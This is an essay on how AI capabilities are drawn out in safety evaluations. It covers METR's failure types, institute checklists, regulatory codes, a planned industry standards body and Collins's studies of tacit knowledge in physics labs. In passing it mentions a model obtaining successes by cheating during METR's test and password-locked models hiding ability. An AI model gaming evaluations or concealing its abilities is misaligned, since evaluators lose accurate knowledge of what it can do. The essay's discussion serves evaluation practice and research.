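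The evaluator needs one set of tasks for development and another for the final test. She trains the model at least a little to follow instructions and use tools, gives it a command line and a way to manage long tasks, and picks the best-performing version if she has several. Then she works through the development tasks, repeatedly looking for the most important causes of failure and trying to remove them. METR sorts the causes into three types:

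| Type | Meaning | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | Unrelated to ability, and one small fix works for nearly all tasks | The scaffold cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
| Tradeoff | Easy to fix for one kind of task, but the fix may hurt on others | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it in development and accept what remains |
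| "Real" | No obvious fix | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult concept | Count it as a failure, after an honest attempt to fix it in development |

These rules can change a result considerably. In the invented test, the model solved 9 of the 24 held-back programs, but three of the failures did not come from wrong conclusions. The refusal is spurious, and the run that exhausted its memory is too if someone had set up the machine wrongly. Counting both as successes gives 11 out of 24, or 46%. The run that used up its tokens is probably a tradeoff, but if the tester also treats it as spurious, the score is 12 out of 24. The developer had planned to restrict the model if it solved more than half the programs. The original 37.5% was well below that limit. At 12 the developer would still release the model to everyone, but one more success would change the decision. Fixing the causes and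 rerunning the three programs would be more accurate than counting them as solved, and would give a score from 9 to 12.

METR's procedure deliberately errs toward high scores. It treats a drop in score after the evaluator excludes or repeats runs as a sign of manipulation, because someone who wants a reassuring result could otherwise get one by discarding successful runs.

The invented tester stopped because of a deadline, which is not a valid reason under METR's rule. An evaluator may stop once she has dealt with every spurious failure and has either addressed all the major types of failure or addressed the top five and found new types emerging. The tester had fixed the cut-off instructions, the refusals and the token limit. She had also tried two ways of reducing the wrong conclusions, without much success. It is up to her to decide whether "wrong conclusions" is one type of failure or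 several, and that determines whether she has done enough to stop.

A third party can check some of this by reading the transcripts of the final test, where every failed run should have a summary of what went wrong. METR also lists warning signs. A low success rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation, because success rates should fall as tasks get harder. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests that the method fits only the tasks it was tuned on. In the invented test this gap looks small, with 39% on the tuning programs and 37.5% on the others. The evaluators also declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR wanted another team to try to improve it later, to see whether the declaration had been right.

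METR called these recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". It had not yet carried out a full evaluation with the method or confirmed by experiment that the three types of failure behave as described. Classifying failures also doesn't settle how to count successes that a model obtained by cheating, which was the main difficulty when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026.

### A checklist for one institute

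UK AISI, by contrast, wrote its protocol because its research groups were running elicitation experiments in different ways, and lessons from one model or task often didn't carry over to another. Over two months, one of its teams standardised the practice across the institute.

The checklist starts with a baseline. In the invented test, this was the plain prompt, which solved 11 of the 72 tuning programs. Without that figure, nobody could tell that repairing the instructions led to seven more being solved. Besides running the pilot, fixing glaring failures and searching through prompts, the researcher has to decide what kind of analysis the experiment will support, keep material from the tuning tasks out of the final ones, and check that the model is using its tools properly. Everyone reports successes and failures in the same format.

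A researcher who stops after exhausting a list of prompt techniques can easily prove they did so, but the model may still be failing for a trivial reason that no prompt addresses. METR's stopping rule is based on the failures themselves, which is closer to what matters, but it relies on the evaluator's judgement about what caused them.

The value of a pilot depends heavily on its size. The invented tester spent $144 on a full round of 72 programs before she discovered that the scaffold was cutting off instructions. Suppose the fault affected only the seven programs gained by repairing it, or about one in ten. A pilot on the 4 programs she had set aside for experiment would have had a 1 − (65/72)^4, or about 34%, chance of including at least one of them. With 20 programs, at a cost of $40, the chance would have been about 87%. A very small pilot is good at catching faults that break every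 task but often misses those that break only a tenth of them. An evaluator with four days might reasonably run a tiny pilot, start the main run and read the transcripts as they arrive.

### Guidance from developers and states

The Frontier Model Forum began documenting its members' common practices in July 2024. Its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* drew on interviews and workshops with safety experts at the member companies. It advises evaluators to consult specialists in the risk concerned, test the finished product as well as the bare model, and consider both ordinary users and attackers. It also advises them, in many cases, to assess how much a model adds to what someone could already find with a search engine.

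The brief's advice on elicitation is short. It recommends trying several kinds of prompt for each task, because small changes in wording can greatly change a score. It has no procedure for choosing among the prompts and no rule for when to stop. Competing companies may find it easiest to agree publicly on advice they all already follow. The brief is also a poor guide to how much the Forum's members know, because the Forum works with more specific material in private.

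The international network of state institutes has produced more detailed guidance. In February 2026, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced a list of key practices and open questions, and by July the network had turned part of that list into a full guidance document. The document builds on NIST's guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, but still linked to the initial public draft of that guidance. NIST calls elicitation "performance optimisation", so searching its documents for "elicitation" may miss relevant passages.

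NAAIMES describes tuning a method on the same data that produces the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. For example, suppose a tester tries six methods on 72 programs, and each method would solve 39% of programs in the long run. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.39 × 0.61/72), or nearly 6 points. If the scores vary independently, the best one will be about 7 points too high on average. In practice the error would be smaller, because some programs are easy for every method and others are hard for every method.

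Held-back programs remove the error, but they require many tasks. An evaluator needs about 92 final tasks to measure a success rate near 40% to within 10 points either way. If final tasks are to make up 20 to 30% of the total, as suggested in the guidance, she needs about 310 to 460 tasks altogether. The network adds in a footnote that the absolute number of tuning tasks usually matters more than the percentages.

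The document's most useful idea is probably its distinction between producing answers and judging them. The same graders should score every model by the same criteria, so that differences between graders don't affect the comparison. The prompts and settings may differ between models if the aim is to find out what each can do, because a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about that model's ability.

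The network also warns that a model can perform worse when a different company hosts it, for example because the host has compressed or misconfigured it. An evaluator can detect this by comparing early results with the developer's published ones and investigating any large difference. This check is a small, practical benefit of disclosure, since it only works if the developer has published its scores and settings.

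The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* summarises the document for evaluators in government and business, and notes that it does not cover how to build new tests or interpret results. The document also leaves out tests of agents, although the network believes many of its practices apply to them. The invented test gives the model tools and repeated steps, so it is mostly outside the document's scope, as are many tests of the hacking abilities that worry governments.

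The members also left some questions within that scope open. UK AISI's list includes which steps an evaluator with little money should prioritize, how much to share about methods that draw out worrying abilities, and how flexible a report template should be. A rigid template makes reports easy to compare but leaves less room for the unusual details that another team may most need.

### Asking a panel of experts

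A document written by one organisation, or negotiated between several, reflects the views of the people who took part. A Delphi study is meant to reduce this problem. The organisers ask a panel to rate a list of statements, show the members an anonymous summary of the ratings, and then ask them to rate the statements again. Members can change their minds without embarrassment, and senior or talkative members have less influence than they would at a meeting.

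Evals-Consensus, an initiative that began recruiting participants in early 2026, applied this method to evaluation practice. It registered its protocol in advance and sought people from governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice, according to the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). It published its first guidance in June after a public consultation. The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reports that the guidance recommends shared practices for constructing, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations, and that individuals and organisations worldwide signed a statement in support.

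*Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a systematic review that prepares a list of statements for a later Delphi process. The reviewers search papers for all statements that recommend a practice, warn against one or describe a common failure, then classify, group and combine them. The review is thorough, but it covers only published work, so a developer's unpublished method for getting the best performance from its model would enter the list only if one of its staff suggested it.

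Whether a practice passes can also depend on how the organisers count agreement. Suppose 40 panellists, ten each from developers, outside evaluators, governments and universities, vote on whether every evaluation must begin with a pilot, and the threshold is 80%. If five of the evaluators and nine people from each of the other groups agree, the total is 32 out of 40 and the practice passes, even though half of the evaluators, who would have to carry it out under time pressure, oppose it. If every group had to reach 80%, the practice would fail. Agreement in every group is stronger evidence than a high total that the people a practice affects will accept it.

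A consensus study can't show whether experts are right about what works, even if they all agree, but an experiment could. Researchers could give twenty teams the same password-locked model, provide ten of them with a checklist, and compare how much of the hidden ability each group recovers. The teams would need similar experience and equal time, and the result would apply most directly to the kinds of ability the researchers had hidden. The experiment would provide the first direct evidence on whether the checklist improves elicitation, and it could be done in a few days with a small model.

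### From advice to obligation

Written standards differ in whom they bind and who gets to see the result:

| Document | Who follows it | What it asks about elicitation | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's guidelines | Anyone who wants to | A full procedure with a stopping rule | A reviewer can read the transcripts and the evaluators' declaration |
| UK AISI's checklist | The institute's own researchers | A baseline, a pilot, and a thorough search of prompts and tools | Colleagues see successes and failures |
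| The network's guidance, building on NIST's draft | Third-party evaluators, voluntarily | Separate tasks for tuning, and a record of every change | The evaluator keeps full logs, with no fixed recipient |
| The reporting standard for chemical and biological tests | Developers that adopt it | An account of how the developer tested the model | Readers of the published model report |
| AEF-1 | Evaluators that adopt it | Working conditions, such as enough time | The public can learn of shortfalls, as with SecureBio's four days |
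| EU code of practice | Developers that sign it | State-of-the-art elicitation | The European Commission's AI Office |

Some reporting standards deliberately leave out elicitation. *Audit Cards* told its interviewees that the cards would cover who the auditors were, how much time and computation they had, and any conflicts of interest, but not their elicitation techniques. ISED proposes that evaluators disclose at least a test's purpose, its method, the model and settings, and the limits of the result, including its statistical uncertainty. An evaluator could disclose all of this on one page without reporting any failed prompts.

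The reporting standard for chemical and biological tests goes further. Its designers present it as a first version for others to improve, and they acknowledge that even a very detailed report may not let an outsider reproduce every result, because the developer may have used a private version of the model, the scaffold or the test.

The EU code has the most force. Signing is voluntary, but the obligations behind the code come from the EU's AI Act, which is law. A company that doesn't sign has to show that it complies in some other way, which *Audit Cards* considered the less likely choice because of the legal uncertainty. The third appendix of the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity (the result is sound for the test itself), external validity (it holds outside the test) and reproducibility. It also commits signatories to state-of-the-art elicitation, which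 should at least match the tools and scaffolds that customers are expected to use and what relevant attackers could do with the model. The developer then describes its evaluations in a report to the AI Office, but does not have to publish all of it.

A duty to use the state of the art can become stricter as methods improve, without changes to the code. But the AI Office can judge a developer only against methods it knows about, so in the formula for the elicitation gap it takes the maximum over only the methods that somebody has disclosed. How strict the duty is therefore depends on how much developers share. If one company keeps a much better scaffold private, the others can meet the standard with a worse one. The AI Office might notice from companies' reports that one elicits far more than another, but it would face the same confidentiality problem as any other intermediary if it tried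 to help the weaker one.

Regulators also have to decide how much testing to demand. AI Evaluation Digest describes an article in *Science* in which experts from the AI Office and other institutions propose a test of proportionality. They ask whether an evaluation is suitable for its purpose and necessary, and then weigh its burden against its effectiveness. This test is hard to apply to elicitation because an evaluator often can't know whether another week of work was necessary until she has done it.

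Publishers of research could also impose obligations. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose that NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, require reproducibility from any paper claiming that an advanced model is safe enough to release. They argue that the most consequential safety claims are often the least reproducible, and that this is a flaw in the evaluation itself rather than just a lack of openness. The proposal would apply to academics and to any developer that submits a paper, but not to a developer that makes the same claim in a system card.

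### A standards authority and a declaration

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with other leading developers on a standards body. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes it as a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American brokers. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies planned to proceed without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, was still tentative, and there were several candidates for chief executive.

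According to later reports described in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), the authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers were unclear. The companies had originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order that would have provided it did not win enough support within the administration. TNW, which published Stan's article, had not independently verified the plan.

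The comparison with brokers is misleading because the AI body would lack oversight. FINRA, the brokers' organisation, can fine or expel a member, and a federal agency supervises it. Companies could leave the AI body at will and nobody would supervise it, so it would have much less power over a member that tested badly. Bill Gates has said self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has also criticised the industry's plans to police itself. Certifying auditors seems the most troubling of the three tasks, because the companies that created the Authority would have some control over who may examine them.

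Another objection is that common standards could shut out new companies, which is what the head of the FTC meant when he accused the largest developers of digging a moat. Suppose, using invented figures, that testing a model to the Authority's standard costs any developer $5 million. That is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but 10% for one with $50 million. The objection is strongest if customers or insurers refuse to deal with uncertified companies, since the standard would then be voluntary in name only.

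OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* argues the opposite. If different countries base their rules on the same evaluations, a company needs to test its model only once, which could lower costs and make it easier for new companies to enter the market. A public standard also gives a newcomer know-how that its larger rivals have spent years acquiring. A standard could plausibly help or hinder newcomers, and the balance probably depends on what the Authority supplies with it. A small company could cope with demanding rules if it also got a working harness and access to the test tasks. Without them, it would have to hire people the large developers already employ. The rules could also exempt models that are clearly too weak to be dangerous.

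BetaKit reports that Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed the Paris call for AI safety and security in November, together with ten AI companies, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI. The companies agreed to allow some independent testing of their models, give early warnings, and shut systems down when things go badly wrong. The signatories also promised to disclose the capabilities and risks of frontier models, and to develop and follow common technical standards.

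The last promise could help spread elicitation methods if the standards cover them. The reported commitments include no rule for how hard an evaluator should try before concluding that a model lacks an ability, and it isn't clear how anyone would enforce them. The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed. Google is one of the three companies behind the planned Authority, so two sets of common standards could develop side by side, with Anthropic and OpenAI committed to both.

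### Fixed rules and moving models

How quickly a written protocol goes out of date depends on what it specifies. METR's 2024 guidelines suggest checking the procedure on a reference model such as GPT-4, but that check would now reveal little about a test of current models. Their advice to keep tuning tasks separate from test tasks and to read the transcripts of failed runs still holds. Specific limits go out of date fastest. For example, a protocol that required the plain harness for ARC-AGI-3 would have badly understated GPT-6 Astra's ability.

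Lists of approved benchmarks also go out of date. AI Evaluation Digest describes an analysis of 60 benchmarks, half of which had become so easy that they no longer separated the best models. The main causes were the age of the benchmark and the number of questions. Keeping the questions private did not reliably prevent this, so the tests named in a standard will need regular replacement even if their questions never leak.

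Models change faster than committees can write guidance about them. The network of state institutes formed in November 2024 and completed its first guidance 20 months later, and the document doesn't properly cover agents. A standard might last longer if it built on the guidance's distinction between judging answers and producing them. The scoring rules, the separation of tasks and the contents of the record could stay fixed for years, while a separate list of current methods, limits and known faults is updated every few months. Somebody would have to maintain the list, and developers would have to report what they had learned.

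It is harder to stop teams from doing only the minimum. If a checklist requires fine-tuning, a team can comply by fine-tuning on mediocre worked answers. METR's declaration is a better target because it is about the result, and another team can prove it wrong.

Suppose extra elicitation would cost a developer $20,000 in staff time. A second team retests one model in ten, and each retest has an 80% chance of exposing a large gap. A developer that skips the work then has an 8% chance of being exposed, so it has a reason to do the work if exposure would cost more than $20,000/0.08, or $250,000. Bad publicity alone might cost a large company more than that.

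But staff time is only part of the cost. If there is also a 10% chance that better elicitation would reveal a dangerous ability and cause a $50 million launch delay, the expected cost of thorough elicitation rises to $5.02 million. Exposure would then have to cost nearly $63 million to change the decision. (These figures are also invented, and they leave out any harm the model might do.) Developers are therefore most tempted to do the minimum on the models that most need thorough testing. A standard could counter this by retesting the models closest to a danger threshold every time and choosing the rest at random.

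## Field studies of craft knowledge

Even a good protocol leaves some decisions to the evaluator. METR's stopping rule, for example, depends on the evaluator's judgement of what caused each failure, and UK AISI refers to "elicitation craftsmanship". A better manual might be enough to share such judgement if it just hasn't been written down yet, but if it can't be written down, developers that want to share it will have to lend one another staff. There seems to be no study of which is true of AI evaluators, so the evidence has to come from other skilled work, mainly in physics laboratories, schools and hospitals.

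### Knowing more than we can tell

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. He started from the premise that "we can know more than we can tell". *To Know is to Be* (Bartholomaei, 2005) retells his best-known example, that people can pick a familiar face out of a crowd but can't say how. Yet police can get a good likeness by having a witness choose among pictures of noses and mouths. This method draws out much of a description that the witness couldn't have given unaided.

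Polanyi also described a carpenter hammering a nail. Kimble's *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge* explains that the carpenter focuses on the nail and is aware of the hammer only as something that guides his hand. An experienced evaluator probably reads a transcript in a similar way. She focuses on what the model is trying to do, and might struggle to list the cues that made her suspicious.

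Polanyi's strongest claim was that all explicit knowledge depends on tacit knowledge, since a map or a formula means nothing to someone who can't read it. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why some manuals fail, because it applies as much to cookery books, from which people do learn to cook, as to laser physics. Finding out which manuals fail, and why, required watching people try to use them.

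### A laser that nobody built from the papers

In the late 1960s, laboratories in many countries were trying to make gas lasers more powerful by raising the gas pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory succeeded in 1968, but its "TEA laser" remained an official secret until the laboratory announced it in early 1970. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied the attempts to copy it. He found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were building it, interviewed their scientists, and later visited the North American laboratories that had helped them.

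The laser was a good choice because it was easy to tell whether it worked. It was also fairly cheap, at £500 to £2,000, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working one. Two attempts relied on people who had all the details but had never built the laser themselves, and both failed.

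Scientists left some details out of their articles on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always shows you have done the work but never gives enough detail for anyone else to do it. Scientists withheld information from visitors more politely. One said he told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth", and hosts answered questions without volunteering anything.

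The builders could not have explained everything even if they had wanted to, because they did not fully understand the device. One had four conflicting theories of how it worked. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory saw that another group's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer (roughly, how strongly it resists changes in current). People at the time thought the inductance was insignificant, and he noticed its role only because of his previous experience.

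A document can also mislead by being too exact. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they needed very precise machining. A British laboratory found this impossibly difficult, and Collins estimates that help from another group could have saved it six months and £2,000. Scientists elsewhere in Britain had made working electrodes by filing them roughly to shape from templates, and an American laboratory had successfully used lengths of aluminium banister rail.

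The British laboratories mostly did not help one another, and most of the know-how came through a government laboratory that Collins calls Grimbledon. Collins thinks Grimbledon shared because it was so far ahead of the universities that it had nothing to fear from them. In the earlier example of two developers, by contrast, the one that was far ahead had the least reason to share. The difference may be that Grimbledon was protecting its prestige and had no customers to lose, which makes it more like a state institute than a company. Teaching still took time away from research, and one of the laser's inventors said that invitations to speak had halted his development programme for a year.

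The study's main weakness is that deliberate secrecy and tacit knowledge would each make papers insufficient, and both were present. Collins also concedes that a new experimental field probably suited his argument unusually well. Towards the end of his research, a journal published much fuller instructions, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory planned to follow them, but first telephoned the authors to check the tolerances. After the call, it decided to make the electrodes from a different material. Collins did not yet know whether the laboratory's laser would work.

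### The quality factor of sapphire

His second study had less of this problem, because by the time he observed the work, the scientists wanted to help one another. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) concerns the quality factor, or Q, which indicates how long an object rings after someone strikes it. Physicists wanted mirrors with a high Q for gravitational-wave detectors because they add less noise to the signal.

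If a crystal vibrates f times a second, and the vibration takes τ seconds to shrink to 37% of its original size, then

Q = π × f × τ.

Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had claimed for about 20 years to have measured Q values of up to 400 million in sapphire at room temperature. In a small crystal that vibrates 40,000 times a second, that gives a τ of about 53 minutes. (Collins writes of ringing times of tens of years, apparently because he took Q for a number of seconds.) Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match the result, but before the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had got above about 50 million.

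The difficulty was in holding the crystal. The experimenters hung it in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, set it ringing, and measured the decay with a laser. Energy also escaped through the thread and its clamp, and these losses add up:

1/Q(measured) = 1/Q(crystal) + 1/Q(support).

Suppose the crystal's true value is 400 million but the support would limit even a perfect crystal to 21 million. The measured value is then 20 million, and we can learn almost nothing about the crystal from it. Collins points out that the experiment could easily give a reading that was too low but hardly ever one that was too high. A low score on an AI evaluation is ambiguous in the same way.

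In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow. A Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying 20 ways of suspending it without getting a reading above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this piece was not as good as he had said.

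The Glasgow group had watched Checkhov work and seen his small adjustments improve their readings, so they didn't give up on the Russians at this point, as an outsider reasonably might have. Checkhov came back in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and after spending 90 hours in the laboratory in one week, they measured a Q of over 100 million. An American-grown crystal gave a similar result, so the high Q did not depend on the Russian sapphire. A member of the Glasgow group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

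Most of what they had learned sounds simple once someone has said it:

| Part of the work | Glasgow's earlier practice | Checkhov's practice | Why reading had not been enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum | Pump for about two and a half hours before each run | Pump for half as long, and save the best vacuum for the final run | Reports are unlikely to describe exploratory runs |
| Length of thread | Similar to that planned for the full-scale detectors | As short as possible | A book showed a short thread, but readers could take the drawing for a rough sketch |
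| Material | Steel piano wire | Fine Chinese silk, with polished tungsten for the final measurement | Nobody could describe the right degree of polish |
| Grease | A laboratory grease | Pork fat, or grease from the nose or behind the ear | The same book recommended pork fat, but there were no words for the right amount |
| Persistence | Accept a value after a morning of similar readings | Keep making tiny changes for days | Papers don't say how hard the work was |

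The last row may have mattered most. The leader of the Glasgow group, whom Collins calls Donald, said that above all they had learned patience.

Collins suggests that papers should report how difficult a result was to obtain. His sample wording gives 17 months and about 165 runs for the first success, and about seven runs for each new sample after that. A newcomer could use such figures to decide how long to persist. If a practised team succeeds in one run out of seven, and the runs are independent, an equally skilled newcomer has a 66% chance of at least one success in seven runs and a 95% chance in 20. Seven failures in a row would therefore be weak evidence of a problem, but 20 would suggest that something was wrong. An evaluator could add a similar line to her record in a few minutes.

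The case does not prove that personal contact was necessary. Collins himself mentions that an Australian group using tungsten wire reported an independent replication in July 1999. Skilled people can sometimes rediscover a craft, though it is hard to say how much earlier reports of success helped the Australians.

### Untold, bodily and shared knowledge

In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds. Stephen Henry, a physician writing in the Polanyi Society's journal, explains that the book is mainly about which kinds people could in principle make fully explicit and which will always stay tacit.

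| Kind | Example | Could someone write it down? | Likely examples in evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational: merely untold | The shorter pumping time | Yes, if the holder is willing and knows that it matters | Failed prompts, a memory limit that nobody reported |
| Somatic: in the body | Balancing on a bicycle | In principle, but reading it would not teach anyone to balance | Almost nothing |
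| Collective: held by a community | Cycling in city traffic, where riders need to know what drivers expect | Not fully, because it changes as the community changes | What counts as cheating, or as an unfair hint |

In the sapphire paper, Collins used an earlier and finer classification. He attributed most of what passed from Moscow to Glasgow to differences in what each group noticed, things that had to be shown, and habits whose importance nobody had recognised. He found no sign of the deepest kind of tacit knowledge, which people absorb as they absorb the grammar of their first language, because the two groups already shared a scientific language. So in the best-documented case of tacit knowledge in a laboratory, someone could have written down most of that knowledge, at least roughly, once they knew what to write.

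### Observation and questioning

Researchers in teaching and nursing have worked on how to find out what to write down about "professional craft knowledge", their term for what practitioners learn mainly by doing the job.

Sally Brown and Donald McIntyre's *Making Sense of Teaching* (1993) started with Scottish pupils, who described what their teachers did well. The researchers watched some of these teachers at work and interviewed them soon after the lessons about what had gone well. They asked about events that both sides had just seen and avoided general questions about teaching, which tend to get textbook answers. The teachers mostly explained their actions as ways to bring about or restore a state of activity that they considered normal and desirable for that class at that point in the lesson. They adjusted what they did to the time available and the pupils in front of them.

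Angie Titchen and Steven Ersser applied the idea to nursing in a 2001 book, *Practice Knowledge and Expertise in the Health Professions*. They too recommend observation, interviews and storytelling, but they also want other practitioners to examine the account critically. This matters because skilled people can be wrong about why their methods work, as was the laboratory that believed in precise electrodes.

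Donald Schön's *The Reflective Practitioner* (1983) deals with what professionals do when something surprises them. In its best-known case, an architecture student can't fit her school building to a sloping site. Her teacher sketches over her drawings and talks as he works, trying out a different geometry and noticing how each change affects the rest of the design. Schön called this reflection-in-action and distinguished it from thinking about the work afterwards. The teacher voices much of his reasoning only because he is working on a real problem in front of someone who needs to understand it.

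All of this would be easy to try with evaluators. Suppose a colleague sits beside the invented tester while she reads failed transcripts, and asks what made her stop at a certain line. She might say that the model asked where to save its answer even though the location was in the instructions, which made her suspect that the scaffold had cut them off. The colleague can turn this into a rule to check that the message arrived intact whenever a model asks for something it has already been told. Applying the rule to the 61 failures from the first round would show how often it finds a real fault. This step guards against the method's main weakness, that people asked for their reasons often give a plausible one that isn't the real one.

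### The economists' objection

Some economists think the idea of tacit knowledge is applied too broadly. In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) offer what they call a sceptical economist's guide to it. According to Kimble, they accept that some knowledge is impossible to articulate but set it aside as "not very interesting". They focus on the much larger category of knowledge that people could write down but haven't, and treat whether to codify it as an ordinary decision about costs and benefits.

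They also argue that observers often mistake codified knowledge for tacit knowledge because the "codebook" is out of sight. Members of an expert group may know their manual so well that they never open it, so a visitor concludes that they work by instinct. An outsider could easily make this mistake about a team that sorts failed runs in seconds because its members all learned METR's three types of failure years ago.

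Collins's own evidence partly supports them. The early laser papers gave little detail because their authors wanted credit for being first, and later authors with a different purpose wrote a far more detailed article. *More on Tacit Knowledge* (Foss, 2007) describes another criticism, that "tacit knowledge" often just redescribes what it is meant to explain. Saying that an evaluator finds faults because of her tacit knowledge adds little to saying that she is good at finding faults.

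Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall (2002) reply in *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?* that the economists blur the difference between knowing facts and having a skill. They also object to the assumption that codification is always progress. Kimble describes how it went wrong at Xerox, whose early attempts to manage its knowledge recorded how the company thought people should do the work and missed what they actually did, which turned out to be vital. An evaluation manual written by managers could have the same defect.

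The effort of writing craft knowledge down explains much of why it stays unwritten, even if no deeper barrier exists. People in a new field have to agree on terms before anyone can write the manual, and then someone has to keep it current. Bessen's *The Two Faces of Innovation* uses an economic model to suggest that formalising technical knowledge is worthwhile only once the technology is sufficiently developed. AI evaluation may not have reached that point.

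One formula can accommodate both sides. Suppose a manual takes W days to write and U days a year to update, while receiving a visiting team takes V days of the host's time. N teams want to learn, and for a share s of them the manual is enough. The rest need a visit anyway. Over the first year, the manual saves the host time if

N > (W + U) / (s × V).

In an invented example, writing the manual takes 30 days, updating it takes 20 and a visit takes 5. If the manual works for every team, it saves time over visits when there are more than 10 teams. If it works for only 40% of them, there must be more than 25. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, so a member thinking only of the other five would do better to invite them over in either case. The few dozen organisations in the field might be enough to justify a manual, but its author would do the work and the others would get most of the benefit.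 The economists' argument is mostly about the time spent writing (W) and updating (U) and the number of teams (N), while Collins's is about the share of teams the manual works for (s). Both could be right, and nobody has measured s for evaluators.

### Manuals, joint runs, visits and apprenticeships

A second team can copy a scaffold exactly because it has no physical parts to file or grease. The copy can still behave differently on another machine, as Anthropic found when changing the memory limit moved a score by 6 points. Like the inductance of the transformer, the memory limit seemed unimportant until someone investigated it. But once Anthropic had identified it, anyone could record it as a number.

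The two views disagree more about reading transcripts, suspecting a false failure and knowing when to stop:

| Way of sharing | Prediction if the know-how is merely unwritten | Prediction if much of it is tacit |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Works once someone pays to make it thorough and keep it current | New teams keep missing faults, especially on unfamiliar tests |
| Joint run on the same model | Mainly shows what to add to the manual, so one or two are enough | Helps each new team, including teams that have read the manual |
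| Visit | An expensive substitute for a document | Works only if the host has done the work itself, and may take several attempts |
| Apprenticeship | Gets shorter as the documents improve | Stays long for judgements that depend on the community's standards |

Attempts to learn how to build the laser failed when the intermediary had all the details but had never built one. An institute that collects developers' documents and passes them on would be in the same position, so the recipients might fail to make the methods work. By the same reasoning, embedded evaluators should learn more if they run some of the tests themselves than if they only watch and read.

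An experiment could distinguish between the two predictions. Suppose researchers collect 200 failed transcripts, of which 60 are false failures with known causes. An expert team finds 54 of the 60, a new team with only the manual finds 36, and another new team finds 51 after working with the experts for a week. This third team then adds everything it can to the manual, and a fourth team works from the enlarged version. If the fourth team finds about 50, the missing knowledge could be written down but hadn't been. If it finds about 38, the third team learned something that it couldn't pass on in writing. The researchers would need several teams in each group, because some people are better at reading transcripts than others, but they wouldn't need access to any secret model.

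The evidence from AI is limited and mixed. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models, its staff lacked code rather than advice, which fits the economists' view. But METR's poor results with two public scaffolds suggest that having the code isn't always enough, although those scaffolds may just have been worse.

### Where the comparison with physics fails

Evaluation is easier to teach than laser building in some ways. An evaluator can send a colleague the complete record of every run, whereas no document captured how Checkhov tied a thread. Trial and error is also cheaper and faster, since the invented tester could run a full round of 72 programs for $144 without waiting for a vacuum pump. Evaluation also requires hardly any physical skill.

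The line between tacit and codified knowledge can also move. Steinmueller, in *Economics of knowledge codification*, points out that the technologies for codifying knowledge improve. Language models can already search thousands of transcripts for known kinds of failure, so a rule that was once too tedious to apply may now be worth writing down. The models may be worse at noticing kinds of failure that nobody has described yet.

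A more serious difference is that the physicists could tell when they had succeeded, because a working laser lights up and the Moscow group had published a number to aim for. An evaluator who gets 37.5% has no such signal. Collins calls this problem the experimenters' regress. When scientists dispute what the right result is, they can't use the result to decide who did the experiment properly. A higher score from another team can help the evaluator, much as the Moscow figure encouraged the Glasgow group to keep trying, but only if she trusts that the other team checked for contamination and cheating.

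The other problem is time. Western groups failed for 20 years to match the Russian result, but sapphire stayed the same throughout. Even after the scientists began to visit one another, they took about a year to succeed, and a developer may well replace a model sooner than that. Host and visitor would therefore probably do better to spend their week on skills that will outlast the model, such as telling when a score of zero is suspicious, than on prompts that suit that model.

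## Models, experiments and history of collective problem-solving

A visit or a good manual makes one team's testing more like another's. That helps if the other team's method is better, but if every team adopts the same method early, nobody is left looking for a better one. Researchers in several fields have studied when sharing helps a group solve a hard problem and when it leads everyone to settle on the same mediocre answer. They mostly studied simulated people, volunteers and engineers, so applying their results to AI evaluation requires some care.

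### Four teams and a hidden ability

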